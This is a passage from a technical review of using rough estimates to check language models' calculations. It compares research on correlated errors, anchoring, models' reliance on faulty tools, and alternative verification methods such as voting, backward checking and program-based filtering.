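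In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems in areas such as finance, health and physics, and compared which problems each model got right. The correlations between models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was wrong on 54.8% of the problems, and DeepSeek V3.2, which was wrong on 48%. With those error rates, a correlation of 0.65 implies that DeepSeek was wrong on about 77% of the problems Claude got wrong, compared with 48% if their errors had been independent. For the least correlated pair, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini was wrong on about 55% of the problems ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 37% if their errors had been independent.

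This measures whether models fail on the same problems, not whether they give the same wrong number, so it can't provide q either. Some problems are harder for every model. The scoring was also strict, with one answer counted as wrong for giving a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9. Rounding and calculation mistakes made up 68% of all errors. Another 30% involved a wrong formula, a wrong assumption or misused inputs, and these are the errors an estimate might repeat.

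One of the printed errors shows how an estimate can repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. In the problem, seven LEDs that each need 3.6 volts are connected in parallel, together with a resistor, to a 12-volt supply with a current of 5 milliamps, and the task is to find the power the resistor uses. The resistor takes the remaining 8.4 volts, so the answer is 8.4 × 5, or 42 milliwatts. Claude took 5 milliamps as the current through each LED, which makes 35 milliamps in total and gives 294 milliwatts. An estimate of 8 × 5 = 40 milliwatts would expose the error, but an estimate based on the same reading of the current would be about 280 milliwatts, and the check would pass Claude's answer. The wording is ambiguous enough that a different model could easily read it the same way.

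A second model also has to estimate well. In the Fermi experiments, different models' errors on the same questions still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model. But none of 4,928 combinations did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. A weaker model might give a more independent estimate, but its extra errors would cause false alarms.

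### Estimates that follow a number in the prompt

The errors in the estimate and the answer can also become linked if the model sees the computed answer when it estimates, because the answer can pull the estimate towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested it on 11 models with 100 questions. In one set-up, they asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked for the number. In the other, they first mentioned an unrelated number, such as the result of a slot machine.

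Anchoring appeared on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model. The two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates but still followed related numbers fairly often. DeepSeek-R1 showed anchoring on 32% of the questions that first proposed an answer and 15% of those with an unrelated number. Asking a model whether $541.50 looks reasonable before asking for its estimate is similar to proposing an answer first.

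When Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully, the share of questions on which the models anchored rose slightly, from 35% to 37% for one and from 40% to 43% for the other. Giving the models another turn to refine their answers also raised the shares, to 38% and 48%.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a tighter control. They put a sentence about a slot machine before each question, with either a number or a row of Xs in it, and compared the model's preferences among nine numerical options in the two cases. The number moved the average answer by 11% to 20% of the range of options in two Qwen models, but by only 2% to 6% in two Llama models. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

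Newer models can be much less influenced by a number they are shown. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, showed models a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low and said it came from a random-number generator. On an index where 0 means the estimates ignored the number and 1 means they moved as far as it did on a logarithmic scale, Qwen3-8B scored 0.946 and gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.039. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored low.

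The index makes it possible to work out roughly what anchoring would do to a check. Suppose a perfect estimate T moves a fraction λ of the way towards the computed answer A, so that

ln E = (1 − λ) ln T + λ ln A.

With α at 50%, an answer that is too high passes as long as E is at least half of A, which means that

A ≤ T × 2^(1/(1 − λ)).

Without anchoring, the limit is twice the true value. At λ = 0.039 it is 2.06 times, so the anchoring hardly matters. At λ = 0.946 the formula gives a limit of several hundred thousand times the true value. Jhang only tested numbers within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so that figure shouldn't be taken literally, but a check with such a model would catch almost nothing.

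All three experiments asked for facts or quantities that the model may not have known. When a problem supplies its numbers, the model can rely on those instead of the anchor, so anchoring may well be weaker. But a computed answer is a more credible anchor than the output of a slot machine, which could make anchoring stronger.

### Asking for several estimates

A single estimate might follow the anchor, so a system could ask for several and average them. Jhang tried this by asking for five estimates in one response, each with a weight for how likely it was. The results differed by model. The third and fifth columns show the results of the calculation above.

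| Model | Index, one estimate | Highest answer that passes | Index, five estimates | Highest answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | No practical limit | 0.338 | 2.85 times the true value |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 2.06 times | 0.197 | 2.37 times |

Asking for five estimates helped the model that had followed the anchor almost completely, but made the other model somewhat worse. The five estimates aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. In one example, a model gave a probability of 2% when asked once, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five estimates. The weighted average of the five was 1.925%.

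Jhang also tested problems that supply their own percentages and have a calculable answer. Asking for weights along with the five estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights in the final answer changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights rather than from averaging with them. Separate calls would avoid some of this interference, but thirty separate calls reduced the error on Fermi questions by only 1.7%.

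### Keeping the answer out of sight

Anchoring is much easier to prevent than a shared misreading, since a system can withhold the answer from the model making the estimate. Withholding it also guards against a model's bias toward its own work. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared models that could see their earlier answer with models that couldn't, and found that a model was more likely to keep an answer it could see. The models weren't just copying the visible answer, because they changed their answers more often when the researchers replaced it with a wrong one.

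The estimator should not see the answer's equations or intermediate steps, because they can carry a misreading into the estimate even if the final number is hidden. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested a fresh session for a related task, in which a model reviews something it has written. Reviewing only the finished product in a new session worked better than reviewing it twice in the session that produced it, although the two conditions also differed in the language of the review. A second review in the original session showed no clear benefit over a single one. An estimate check can withhold the finished product as well, because the estimator needs only the problem.

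If both steps happen in one conversation, the estimate should come first so that the exact answer can't influence it. But the exact answer may then be biased towards the estimate, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Using two separate conversations avoids both problems, and the order then has no effect on the model. In EVoSS the estimate comes second, and it is unclear from the published description whether the equations are still in the context at that point.

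A fresh context stops one answer from influencing another, but the same model still reads the same words and can make the same error. Althoubi's eight attempts were already separate, as were the first-round answers in Fortuna and Bertalanič, and the errors still coincided.

### Does estimating change the reading?

Piehl and colleagues argue that an estimate can be independent of the answer it checks. In their view, a model that solves a problem repeatedly tends to get confused in the same way each time, while estimating simplifies the problem and leads to different ways of solving it. They point out that EVoSS was more accurate than taking the most common answer from repeated runs of the solver, but the repair step could also explain the higher accuracy.

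The monthly-pass problem supports the argument somewhat, because the model misread the price comparison when it reasoned step by step but not when it estimated. However, the model also read the comparison correctly when it wrote equations for EVoSS, so the example doesn't show an estimate exposing a misreading in the answer it was meant to check.

A rounded estimate may not be independent of the answer it checks, because the model rounds the numbers after choosing the operation. For example, replacing 19 notebooks with 20 makes the multiplication easier but doesn't test whether the model should multiply. The printed EVoSS estimates were full second solutions, but they used the same breakdown of the problem as the equations. A system could at least give the estimator the original problem text.

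An estimate that uses a different method would be more useful, such as one that starts from the faster pipe's time and adjusts it downwards. Prompts might encourage this, but the evidence is weak. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave five models five different templates for breaking down a Fermi question. The variance of the common error fell by about 10% and the team's error fell by 4.6%, but the second reduction was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompts tested.

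It seems safer to assume that a model's estimate often repeats the model's misreadings. Althoubi's figures for full solutions make a q of several tenths plausible, and no published result shows that rough estimates repeat misreadings less often.

### Measuring q

To measure directly how independent the estimate is of the answer, researchers could start with wrong answers whose cause is known. They could have a model write equations for a large set of word problems with awkward numbers, then solve the equations exactly. Each misreading would produce a wrong value W to compare with the true value T. If W and T differ by at least a factor of three, even a rough estimate will usually show which one the model was estimating. The researchers would then ask the model for estimates in fresh contexts, without showing it W, and count how many fall near W.

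Some estimates would land near the wrong answer, W, by chance. If W is three times the true answer, T, and the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, chance should put about as many near a third of T as near W. Subtracting the number near a third of T from the number near W gives roughly the number of estimates that repeat the misreading.

Changing one condition at a time would show where the dependence comes from. The model could estimate from the original text or from its own breakdown of the problem, with W hidden or visible, and a second model could estimate the same problems. The most informative comparison would be between estimates and full second solutions. If both repeat the misreading equally often, estimating is no more independent than solving the problem again.

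About 100 suitable wrong answers would be enough to measure q to within 10 percentage points. A 90%-accurate pipeline would need at least 1,000 problems to produce them, and probably several times that, because many misreadings change the answer by less than a factor of three.

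## What models do when a result looks wrong

Even an accurate, independent estimate helps only if someone acts on the gap between it and the computed answer, and people often don't. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave college students an on-screen calculator that showed wrong answers to some problems. The students thought they were helping to test a tutoring program.

In the first study, the calculator inflated the answers to two of six problems by 15% and rounded them. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1994 − 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious of a result if they re-entered the calculation or submitted the right answer instead of the one on the screen. Students with a working calculator almost never re-entered these calculations.

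The second study raised the error to 120%, because pilot tests with errors of 30%, 60% and 90% had made little difference. The calculator now gave 114 for the first problem and about 1,240 for the second. It also gave a negative answer to −9 × −7 and added 3 to the answer to 0.5 × 0.9. The third study was the same except that students who did well could win a gift card. For each problem, the table shows how many of the students who used the calculator became suspicious.

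| Problem | First study | Second study | Third study, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | Not included | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | Not included | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The paper prints 52% and 38% for the first two problems in the third study, which don't match its own counts.

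With α at 50%, an estimate check would also miss the 15% errors, but with a perfect estimate it would flag every answer that was 120% too high. Most students accepted such an answer to the division problem.

Students with better number skills were more suspicious in all three studies. Concrete wording also made students more suspicious, but only of the larger errors. Some students saw only the arithmetic, such as 1994 − 1942, while others saw the same calculations as word problems, such as finding the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, raising the error to 120% did not significantly change suspicion among students who saw only the arithmetic, but it greatly increased suspicion among those given word problems, where the grandmother's age came out as 114.

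Delaying the answer by four seconds, which might have prompted students to estimate it first, didn't help. Neither did the gift card, which raised students' scores on the other maths questions but didn't make them more suspicious. The paper cites earlier research that found students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it. An estimate check would make that step compulsory.

### A broken calculator for language models

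In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on five language models, all now old. They generated 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), with numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and showed the models each one along with a calculator's result. The result was wrong in one of three ways. If the right answer was 25, the result might have a changed digit (21), an extra digit (205) or a flipped sign (−25).

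The paper reports that accuracy fell by up to 47 points, but its detailed results include a fall of almost 63 points for GPT-3.5. Both figures compare a model's best score across several prompts without a calculator to its score on one basic prompt with a broken calculator. The scores in the table are more comparable because the models reasoned step by step in every condition. Models given the warning were told that the tool could be wrong and asked to verify its output.

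| Model | No calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 52% | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 76% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 93% | 95% |

The stronger models lost little or nothing, and the warning brought every model except Command-R back to at least its score without a calculator.

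Sun and colleagues also asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's result, using 300 right and 300 wrong results. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, the models judged 62% to 92% of the results correctly. Warnings made the smaller models reject too many right results. When the models reasoned step by step, most of their mistakes were also rejections of right results, often because they had miscopied the sum while checking it.

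### Digits or size?

Rejections depended more on how different the two numbers looked than on the numerical gap between them. Sun and colleagues measured how different they looked by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. For example, turning 123 into −123 takes one change but moves the value by 246, while turning 123 into 119 takes two changes and moves it by only 4. Most models also caught a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere, even though the last digit affects the value least.

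All five models rejected far fewer wrong results when the right answer was above a million. They were probably redoing the sum and comparing digits, which gets harder as numbers grow. They don't seem to have been checking the result's rough size, because rounding exposes a tenfold error in 5,000,000 as easily as in 500.

The comparison between how an error looks and how large it is numerically is weaker evidence, because Sun and colleagues measured size as an absolute difference instead of a ratio. A gap of 1,000 is trivial if the answer is a million but huge if it is 50, so even a model that judges size well wouldn't follow that measure closely. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 also detected flipped signs more easily than any other error, although a flipped sign changes only one character.

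Redoing the calculation works when the calculator is at fault, but it won't reveal an error in translating the problem into arithmetic. An independent estimate of the answer's size could reveal that error, but these models seem to have made little use of such estimates.

### A compulsory second look

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, October 2026) reports a similar test of two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models solved 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic using mathematical software. In some runs, a hidden program replaced one of the software's results with a false one.

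| Condition | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True results, no check | 100% | 100% |
| False result, no check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| False result, compulsory second look | 100% | 100% |
| False result, optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| False result, optional check by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The compulsory second look was just a prompt, sent after the model submitted its answer, to check its reasoning, tool use and answer and then submit again. When the results were true, this prompt led each model to reject one correct result in 31 problems, but no final answers got worse.

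The optional checks had little effect because the models rarely used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and the other check in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in 25 of those 26 runs, but Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi point out that models may use a check mainly when an error is already easy to see.

The perfect scores after a second look come from fewer than 30 runs per model, and Sonnet's improvement was not statistically significant. The problems were easy enough for the models to solve without software. The false result also appeared only once, so a model that repeated the request received the true value, which happened in 11 of the 55 runs with a required second look.

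These scores are weak evidence about rough estimates. In the paper's examples, the software returned 31.2 instead of 34.7, 17.6 instead of 16, and −4.5 instead of −5. Each value is 10% off, which is too little for a rough estimate to reveal, and the models caught the errors by recalculating exactly. In another example, the software returned only one solution to a quadratic equation. Haiku treated this as suspect because such equations typically have two. Counting the solutions is a useful check, but it doesn't involve an estimate.

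### When the fault doesn't go away

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran a larger test in which the fault persisted. They gave 14 models 300 calculations and a tool for running code. For each calculation, they multiplied or divided the tool's output by a fixed factor, so running the code again gave the same error, and in half the cases they also reversed the sign. The table shows how often some of the models submitted the false result as their answer.

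| Model | Accuracy without the tool | False result submitted, off by a factor of up to 2 | False result submitted, off by a factor of 2 to 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% |

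With α at 50%, a perfect estimate would flag every result in the last column, because each is wrong by more than a factor of two. About 85% of them are wrong by at least a factor of three, which even a fairly rough estimate would usually catch. Some of these calculations, such as logarithms and powers of awkward numbers, would be harder to estimate. But GPT-5.4 nano could do nearly all the calculations without the tool and still submitted more than half of the grossly wrong results.

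The models caught false results more easily when the sign was reversed. When a false result was within a factor of two of the correct size, they submitted it 56.3% of the time if the sign was right and 14.7% of the time if it was wrong.

Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen3 models in runs where the models submitted a slightly false result. The smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and the correct value in 73%, compared with 96% and 64% for the larger model. In these cases, a separate estimate would have added little information, and the models instead needed a rule that stopped them from submitting the answer.

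The prompt told models to use the tool, which may explain some of their deference. Six of the models repeated the false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but 1.8% of the time when they had no tool and the user stated the same number. Having to do the calculation themselves probably also helped.

Instructions lowered the rate modestly. Telling the six models to compare tool results with what they already knew reduced it from 40.2% to 31.2%, and telling them to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced it to 30.4%. Neither instruction made them less accurate when the tool worked properly.

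Yang and colleagues also tested seven models on 871 word problems with large numbers. The false results were off by a factor of up to two and always had the right sign. The models submitted them 21.5% of the time on average, ranging from about 2% for Gemma 4 12B to 36% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Ignoring correct results

Models can also rely too little on their tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to write and run code while they reason about difficult maths problems. A language model reviewed more than 32,000 of their solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong ones, the reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in more than half of those cases the model followed its reasoning.

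In one example, a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model had reasoned its way to 18 and gave that instead. For each of four models on each of four problem sets, at least 15% of errors were cases in which the model ignored a correct result. For a model that gets 45% of problems wrong, 15% of errors is about 7% of all problems.

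The setting may explain why these models erred in the opposite direction. They had written long arguments of their own before they saw the code's output, whereas models in the broken-tool tests mostly had a single calculation to do. At least one of the models was also told in its prompt that it could choose whether to believe the code's output.

Xu and colleagues' remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has written. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The system takes the highest probability at each of the n positions in the code and calculates their geometric mean:

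C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If C is at least 0.96, the system inserts an instruction into the model's reasoning to believe the code's output. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to consider improving the code or changing the approach. For a three-token program with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, C is 0.956, so the system would insert the second instruction.

This raised average accuracy on five problem sets by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. The average gives each set equal weight. The model with the largest gain, ReTool-32B, improved most on two small competition sets. It gained 13.4 points on one of them (four problems out of 30), but only 2.8 points on a set of 500 problems.

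Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98 all worked well. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model always trusted the code or so high that it never did. Xu and colleagues tried these thresholds on the same five problem sets, but three models also gained 4.4 to 6.7 points on a later competition.

The remedy may not help with translation errors, because a model can be confident in code that solves the wrong problem. In the earlier college example, a model might write the reversed equation with high confidence. C would then be high, and the system would instruct the model to accept the answer of 3,600 professors, an error that a sensible estimate would expose. In the curve example, an estimate couldn't distinguish 17 from 18, but a high C could have led the model to accept its code's answer.

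### Spotting implausible numbers in text

In the broken-tool tests, models mostly judged bare calculations. In *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities*, Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025) tested whether models notice wrong numbers in ordinary writing, such as a private dinner for 100 people instead of 10. They took 5,000 passages from news headlines, scientific papers, Wikipedia, financial tweets and other texts, and changed one number in a copy of each. A model had to say whether a given number in a passage was wrong.

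GPT-4 Turbo, in a version from January 2024, judged 73.8% of the numbers correctly with its best prompt. People judged 78.3% correctly on a sample of 600. Guessing would give 50%. The detailed results make it possible to calculate detection and false-alarm rates:

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 16% |
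| People | 64% | 7% |

GPT-4 caught more of the errors than people did but raised almost four times as many false alarms. If 10% of the numbers were wrong, about 24% of GPT-4's flags would be correct, compared with about 50% for people. Small changes in the wording of the prompts often produced quite different results.

People caught nearly all the errors created by subtracting 1,000 from a number and many of those created by multiplying it by 100 or 1,000. They did badly when the number had changed by 1 or 10, or had been doubled or halved. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed much the same pattern, which suggests that models can respond to a number's size when the text indicates what is normal. However, subtracting 1,000 makes most everyday numbers negative, so some of the errors would have been obvious without any sense of size.

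Models detected errors less often when they had to compare or calculate with other numbers in the passage, as when two people split their profits 80% and 30%. This is a drawback for checking word problems, because the plausibility of an answer usually depends on the other numbers. Sakamoto and colleagues tested models that are now old, so newer ones may do better.

### Who should compare the numbers?

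The evidence favours having fixed code, rather than the model, compare the estimate with the computed answer. Models often skip a check when it is optional, and even when they notice a conflict they may submit the wrong value anyway. A few lines of code can apply the tolerance band every time and hold back any answer that fails. Because the code makes the comparison, the model doesn't need to see the computed answer, which avoids anchoring its estimate. Sun and colleagues suggested having the model produce its own answer first and compare it with the tool's in a separate step, but they didn't test the idea.

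Fixed code won't detect a problem, such as a missing solution to a quadratic equation, unless someone has programmed it to check for that problem. A model could look for such problems in a compulsory second pass, and a flag from either the code or the model could start the repair step.

### Which answer should win?

An estimate should only trigger a repair step, as it does in EVoSS. It shouldn't replace the computed answer, even when it is closer to the truth, as it was in the notebook example.

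Favouring one exact answer over another is also risky. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked models the same maths, science and general knowledge questions twice, once using only tools and once using only what they had learned in training. The last three columns of the table are shares of the conflicts between the two sets of answers.

| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Answer with tools right | Answer from memory right | Neither right |
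|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 51% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 31% | 43% | 26% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 7% | 44% | 48% |

GPT-4o would do better by always trusting the answer it gets with tools than by always trusting its memory, but it would still be wrong in about half of the cases where the two conflict. QwQ would be wrong in nearly all of its conflicts if it always trusted the answer with tools. Cheng and colleagues also tried prompts that warned models about misinformation and gave them extra information to read, but nothing they tried reliably resolved the conflicts. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes a controller that varies how much outside evidence can change a model's answer, depending on the situation.

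The same results show how often a comparison can miss an error. When GPT-4o's answer with tools was wrong, its answer from memory repeated the mistake 58% of the time and disagreed the other 42%. When the answer with tools was right, the two disagreed 9% of the time. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, which makes identical mistakes more likely, and both answers were full attempts instead of estimates.

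A sensible repair step would therefore get another exact answer, preferably by a different method. If the new answer matches the flagged one, the system can keep it, which limits the harm from false alarms. If the new answer differs but agrees with the estimate, it is the better choice. Restarting is less reliable because a misreading may well recur. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi found that restarting after a model had spotted a false result led to the right answer in all 81 runs they could grade, but the fault in their runs appeared only once.

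If the conflict remains, the system should tell the user. A fixed rule should require this too, because in the tests by Yang and colleagues, models warned the user only 1.6% of the time when they submitted a false result from the code tool.

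## How estimate checks compare with other ways of checking

A system could skip the estimate and check its answer against a second exact answer, rather than saving that second answer for the repair step. Several established methods do this. Others test individual steps, units, or the model's internal activity. Researchers have tried these methods on different models and problems, so most of the scores can't be compared directly. Only one experiment seems to have compared an estimate check with another kind of check.

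### Self-consistency

Piehl and colleagues compared EVoSS with self-consistency, which solves a problem several times and takes the most frequent answer. For the self-consistency version, they removed the estimate and the repair step from EVoSS, had GPT-3.5-turbo write equations five times, and took a vote among the solver's answers.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, one run | 69.9% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
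| Solver, five runs and a vote | 75.1% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Full EVoSS | 82.2% | 89.4% | 92.8% |

Voting alone produced 42% of EVoSS's gain over a single run on GSM8K, 67% on SVAMP and 79% on Algebra. On Algebra, EVoSS beat voting by six problems out of 222, but at the other two temperatures it scored below the vote's 90.0%.

The paper doesn't report how many model calls each method made, but its description is detailed enough for a rough count. EVoSS makes three calls for an answer that passes its check: one to split up the problem, one to write equations and one to estimate. If the check flags the answer, EVoSS makes one or two more, and unusable equations can add up to three. The vote takes at least six calls, or ten if the model splits up the problem again each time. So EVoSS probably made fewer calls than the vote it outperformed.

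The vote was at a disadvantage for a different reason. All five of its answers came from equations, which GPT-3.5-turbo handled less well than ordinary text, whereas EVoSS let the model switch to text after a flag. A vote among three answers from equations and two from text would have been a better comparison, because it would have shown whether the estimate itself helps or whether any mix of methods would work as well.

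Voting works when the wrong answers vary enough that none is as common as the right one. Suppose a model solves the pipes problem correctly in 40% of attempts, averages the two times to get 6 hours in 25%, and makes various other mistakes in the rest. With enough attempts, the right answer gets the most votes. If the model averages the times in 45% of attempts instead, 6 hours gets the most votes, and more attempts only make that more certain. The size of the error doesn't matter, so voting can correct a total that is off by 1 as easily as one that is off by a factor of ten. But it can't correct a misreading that the model usually makes.

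### Working backwards

A check can also work backwards from the answer. Wu, Jiang and Shen (2023), in *Get an A in Math*, hid one number in a word problem and asked the model to work it out, assuming its answer was right. If the model recovered the number, the answer passed. Otherwise, for up to five rounds, the model solved the problem again with a hint that the rejected answer was probably wrong.

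In the pipes problem, a system might hide the large pipe's 4 hours and suppose that the two pipes together take 6. The hidden time X must then satisfy

1/8 + 1/X = 1/6,

which gives 24 hours instead of 4, so the answer fails. But a model that averages again would solve (8 + X)/2 = 6, get exactly 4, and pass the wrong answer. Working backwards changes the question, but the model can still misread it in the same way.

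When the model reasons correctly in reverse, this check catches much smaller errors than an estimate can. For the plane that flies out at 150 miles per hour, an incorrect average speed of 225 implies a return speed of 450 instead of the given 300. For the $100 coat, an incorrect final price of $80 implies a second discount of 11.1% instead of the given 10%.

With text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the method raised accuracy from 60.8% to 73.6% on GSM8K and from 74.3% to 86.2% on SVAMP. A vote among ten step-by-step solutions reached 70.7% and 81.7%, with a similar maximum number of model calls. By the paper's description, five full rounds of the method take 22 calls, though problems that pass early take far fewer. The vote takes 20, because each solution needs a second call to extract the answer.

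The check also seems to reject many right answers when a problem contains irrelevant details. On one set of such problems, the model's first answer was right 70.7% of the time, but the process took 3.59 rounds on average. If each round is one check, an average that high means at most 35% of first answers passed, so at least half of the right ones must have failed.

One likely reason is that the system picks the number to hide at random. In a similar problem, Amy is sorting candies into baskets, and Ada has eaten 25 more cookies than Amy. If the system hides the 25, it can't recover that number from any answer about baskets. Accuracy on the first set still rose to 93.1%, so a large gain doesn't prove that a check is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. On two sets of simpler problems, the method identified right answers 88.2% and 89.5% of the time, which suggests fewer false alarms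 there.

Hiding a number can also produce a problem that is ambiguous, has several possible answers, or reveals the hidden number elsewhere in the text. *ReverseMath* (2026), which hides numbers to generate new problems, screens out problems with these flaws.

Later systems test the answer against the problem's conditions more generally. In *ProgCo* (2025), the model writes a program that takes the answer, reasons back to the conditions in the problem and returns true or false. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines backward checking with a forward check that goes through the solution's main claims in order. It accepts an answer only when the same version of the solution passes both checks.

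Forward and backward checks miss different errors. If x² = 9, the answer 3 passes a backward check because it satisfies the equation, even though it leaves out −3. A forward check can reveal the missing solution but may miss a condition in a long argument.

The table shows accuracy on 170 competition problems. The first column of scores averages seven model configurations.

| Method | Average | GPT-5.4 mini, thinking off | DeepSeek-V4 Flash, thinking on |
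|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 45.6% | 22.9% | 88.8% |
| Vote among three solutions | 43.6% | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| ProgCo with a Python interpreter | 50.3% | 24.7% | 88.2% |
| Backward check only | 54.4% | 29.4% | 89.4% |
| Forward check only | 61.4% | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| Both directions | 65.7% | 70.6% | 88.8% |

The combined system corrected 40.3% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.1% of the right ones. ProgCo with Python corrected 12.2% and spoiled 4.2%. A system has to reject an answer before correcting it, so the combined system's detection rate was at least 40.3%.

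Some of the gain probably comes from the extra reasoning that checking involves. GPT-5.4 mini's first answers were right 22.9% of the time with thinking off and 50.6% with it on, so it benefits from reasoning more. DeepSeek-V4 Flash could already reason at length and gained nothing from checking. Zou and colleagues also limited the number of rounds but not the calls or tokens within each round.

The vote among three solutions did worse than a single answer, but this was hardly a fair test of voting. The paper lists a temperature of 0 for the vote, which would make the solutions nearly identical.

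### Solving the problem a second way

Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, added a filter to self-consistency, which they call PROVE. A model writes 16 solutions in ordinary text, and a second model rewrites each one as a Python program. PROVE excludes a solution from the majority vote if the program's output differs from the answer in the text.

Unlike EVoSS, PROVE has a measured detection rate and false-alarm rate. In a test on thousands of solutions, its programs gave a different answer from 66.1% of the wrong solutions and 2.7% of the right ones. At those rates, 73% of mismatches would point to real errors in a pipeline that is right 90% of the time, and 33% would in one that is right 98% of the time.

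Compared with an ordinary vote, the filter raised accuracy on GSM8K from 41.3% to 59.5% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 92.0% to 92.7% for Gemma 2 9B. Toh and colleagues suggest that small models benefit more because they make more slips such as miscalculations.

The choice of second model may matter too. Phi-3-mini, which wrote the programs, solved 86.5% of GSM8K problems on its own, compared with 28.4% for Llama 2 7B. If Phi-3-mini fixed some mistakes while writing the programs, the filter would have favoured solutions that agreed with the stronger model. When Phi-3-mini wrote both the solutions and the programs, the gain was only 0.9 points.

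The filter is best at catching bad arithmetic. In one case, it rejected a solution that added $4.20, $9.45 and $1.35 and got $15.10 instead of $15.00, an error far too small for an estimate to reveal. Toh and colleagues also examined 50 problems that a small Llama model got wrong both with and without the filter. With the filter, calculation errors fell from 20% of the mistakes to none, while misunderstandings rose from 68% to 82%. A program based on a solution that misreads the problem will often contain the same misreading.

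This takes about 48 model calls per problem: 16 for solutions, 16 for answer extractions and 16 for programs. Two-thirds of the calls go to Phi-3-mini, which needs little compute.

More recent work shows that models can produce much more accurate initial answers with programs than with text. Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to solve word problems in Python, in ordinary text, or in Lean, a language also used to check proofs. On 500 problems with six-digit numbers, 95.0% of the Python solutions were correct, compared with 94.6% for Lean and 38.4% for text. The text solutions were limited to 256 tokens, which may have cut some of them short.

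All 500 Python programs ran, so checking whether a program runs would have caught none of the wrong answers. The smallest trained model shows this limitation more clearly. When problems went from two operations to four, its accuracy with Lean fell from 86.5% to 44.0%, but the share of its programs that ran fell only from 98.3% to 96.3%.

These results also show a weakness in checking one full solution against another. If a system used the text solutions to check the Python answers, the two would disagree on at least 57% of the problems, although only 5% of the Python answers were wrong. Most of the false alarms would presumably come from bad arithmetic in the text. A rough estimate avoids much of that arithmetic because it only needs to get the approximate size of the answer right.

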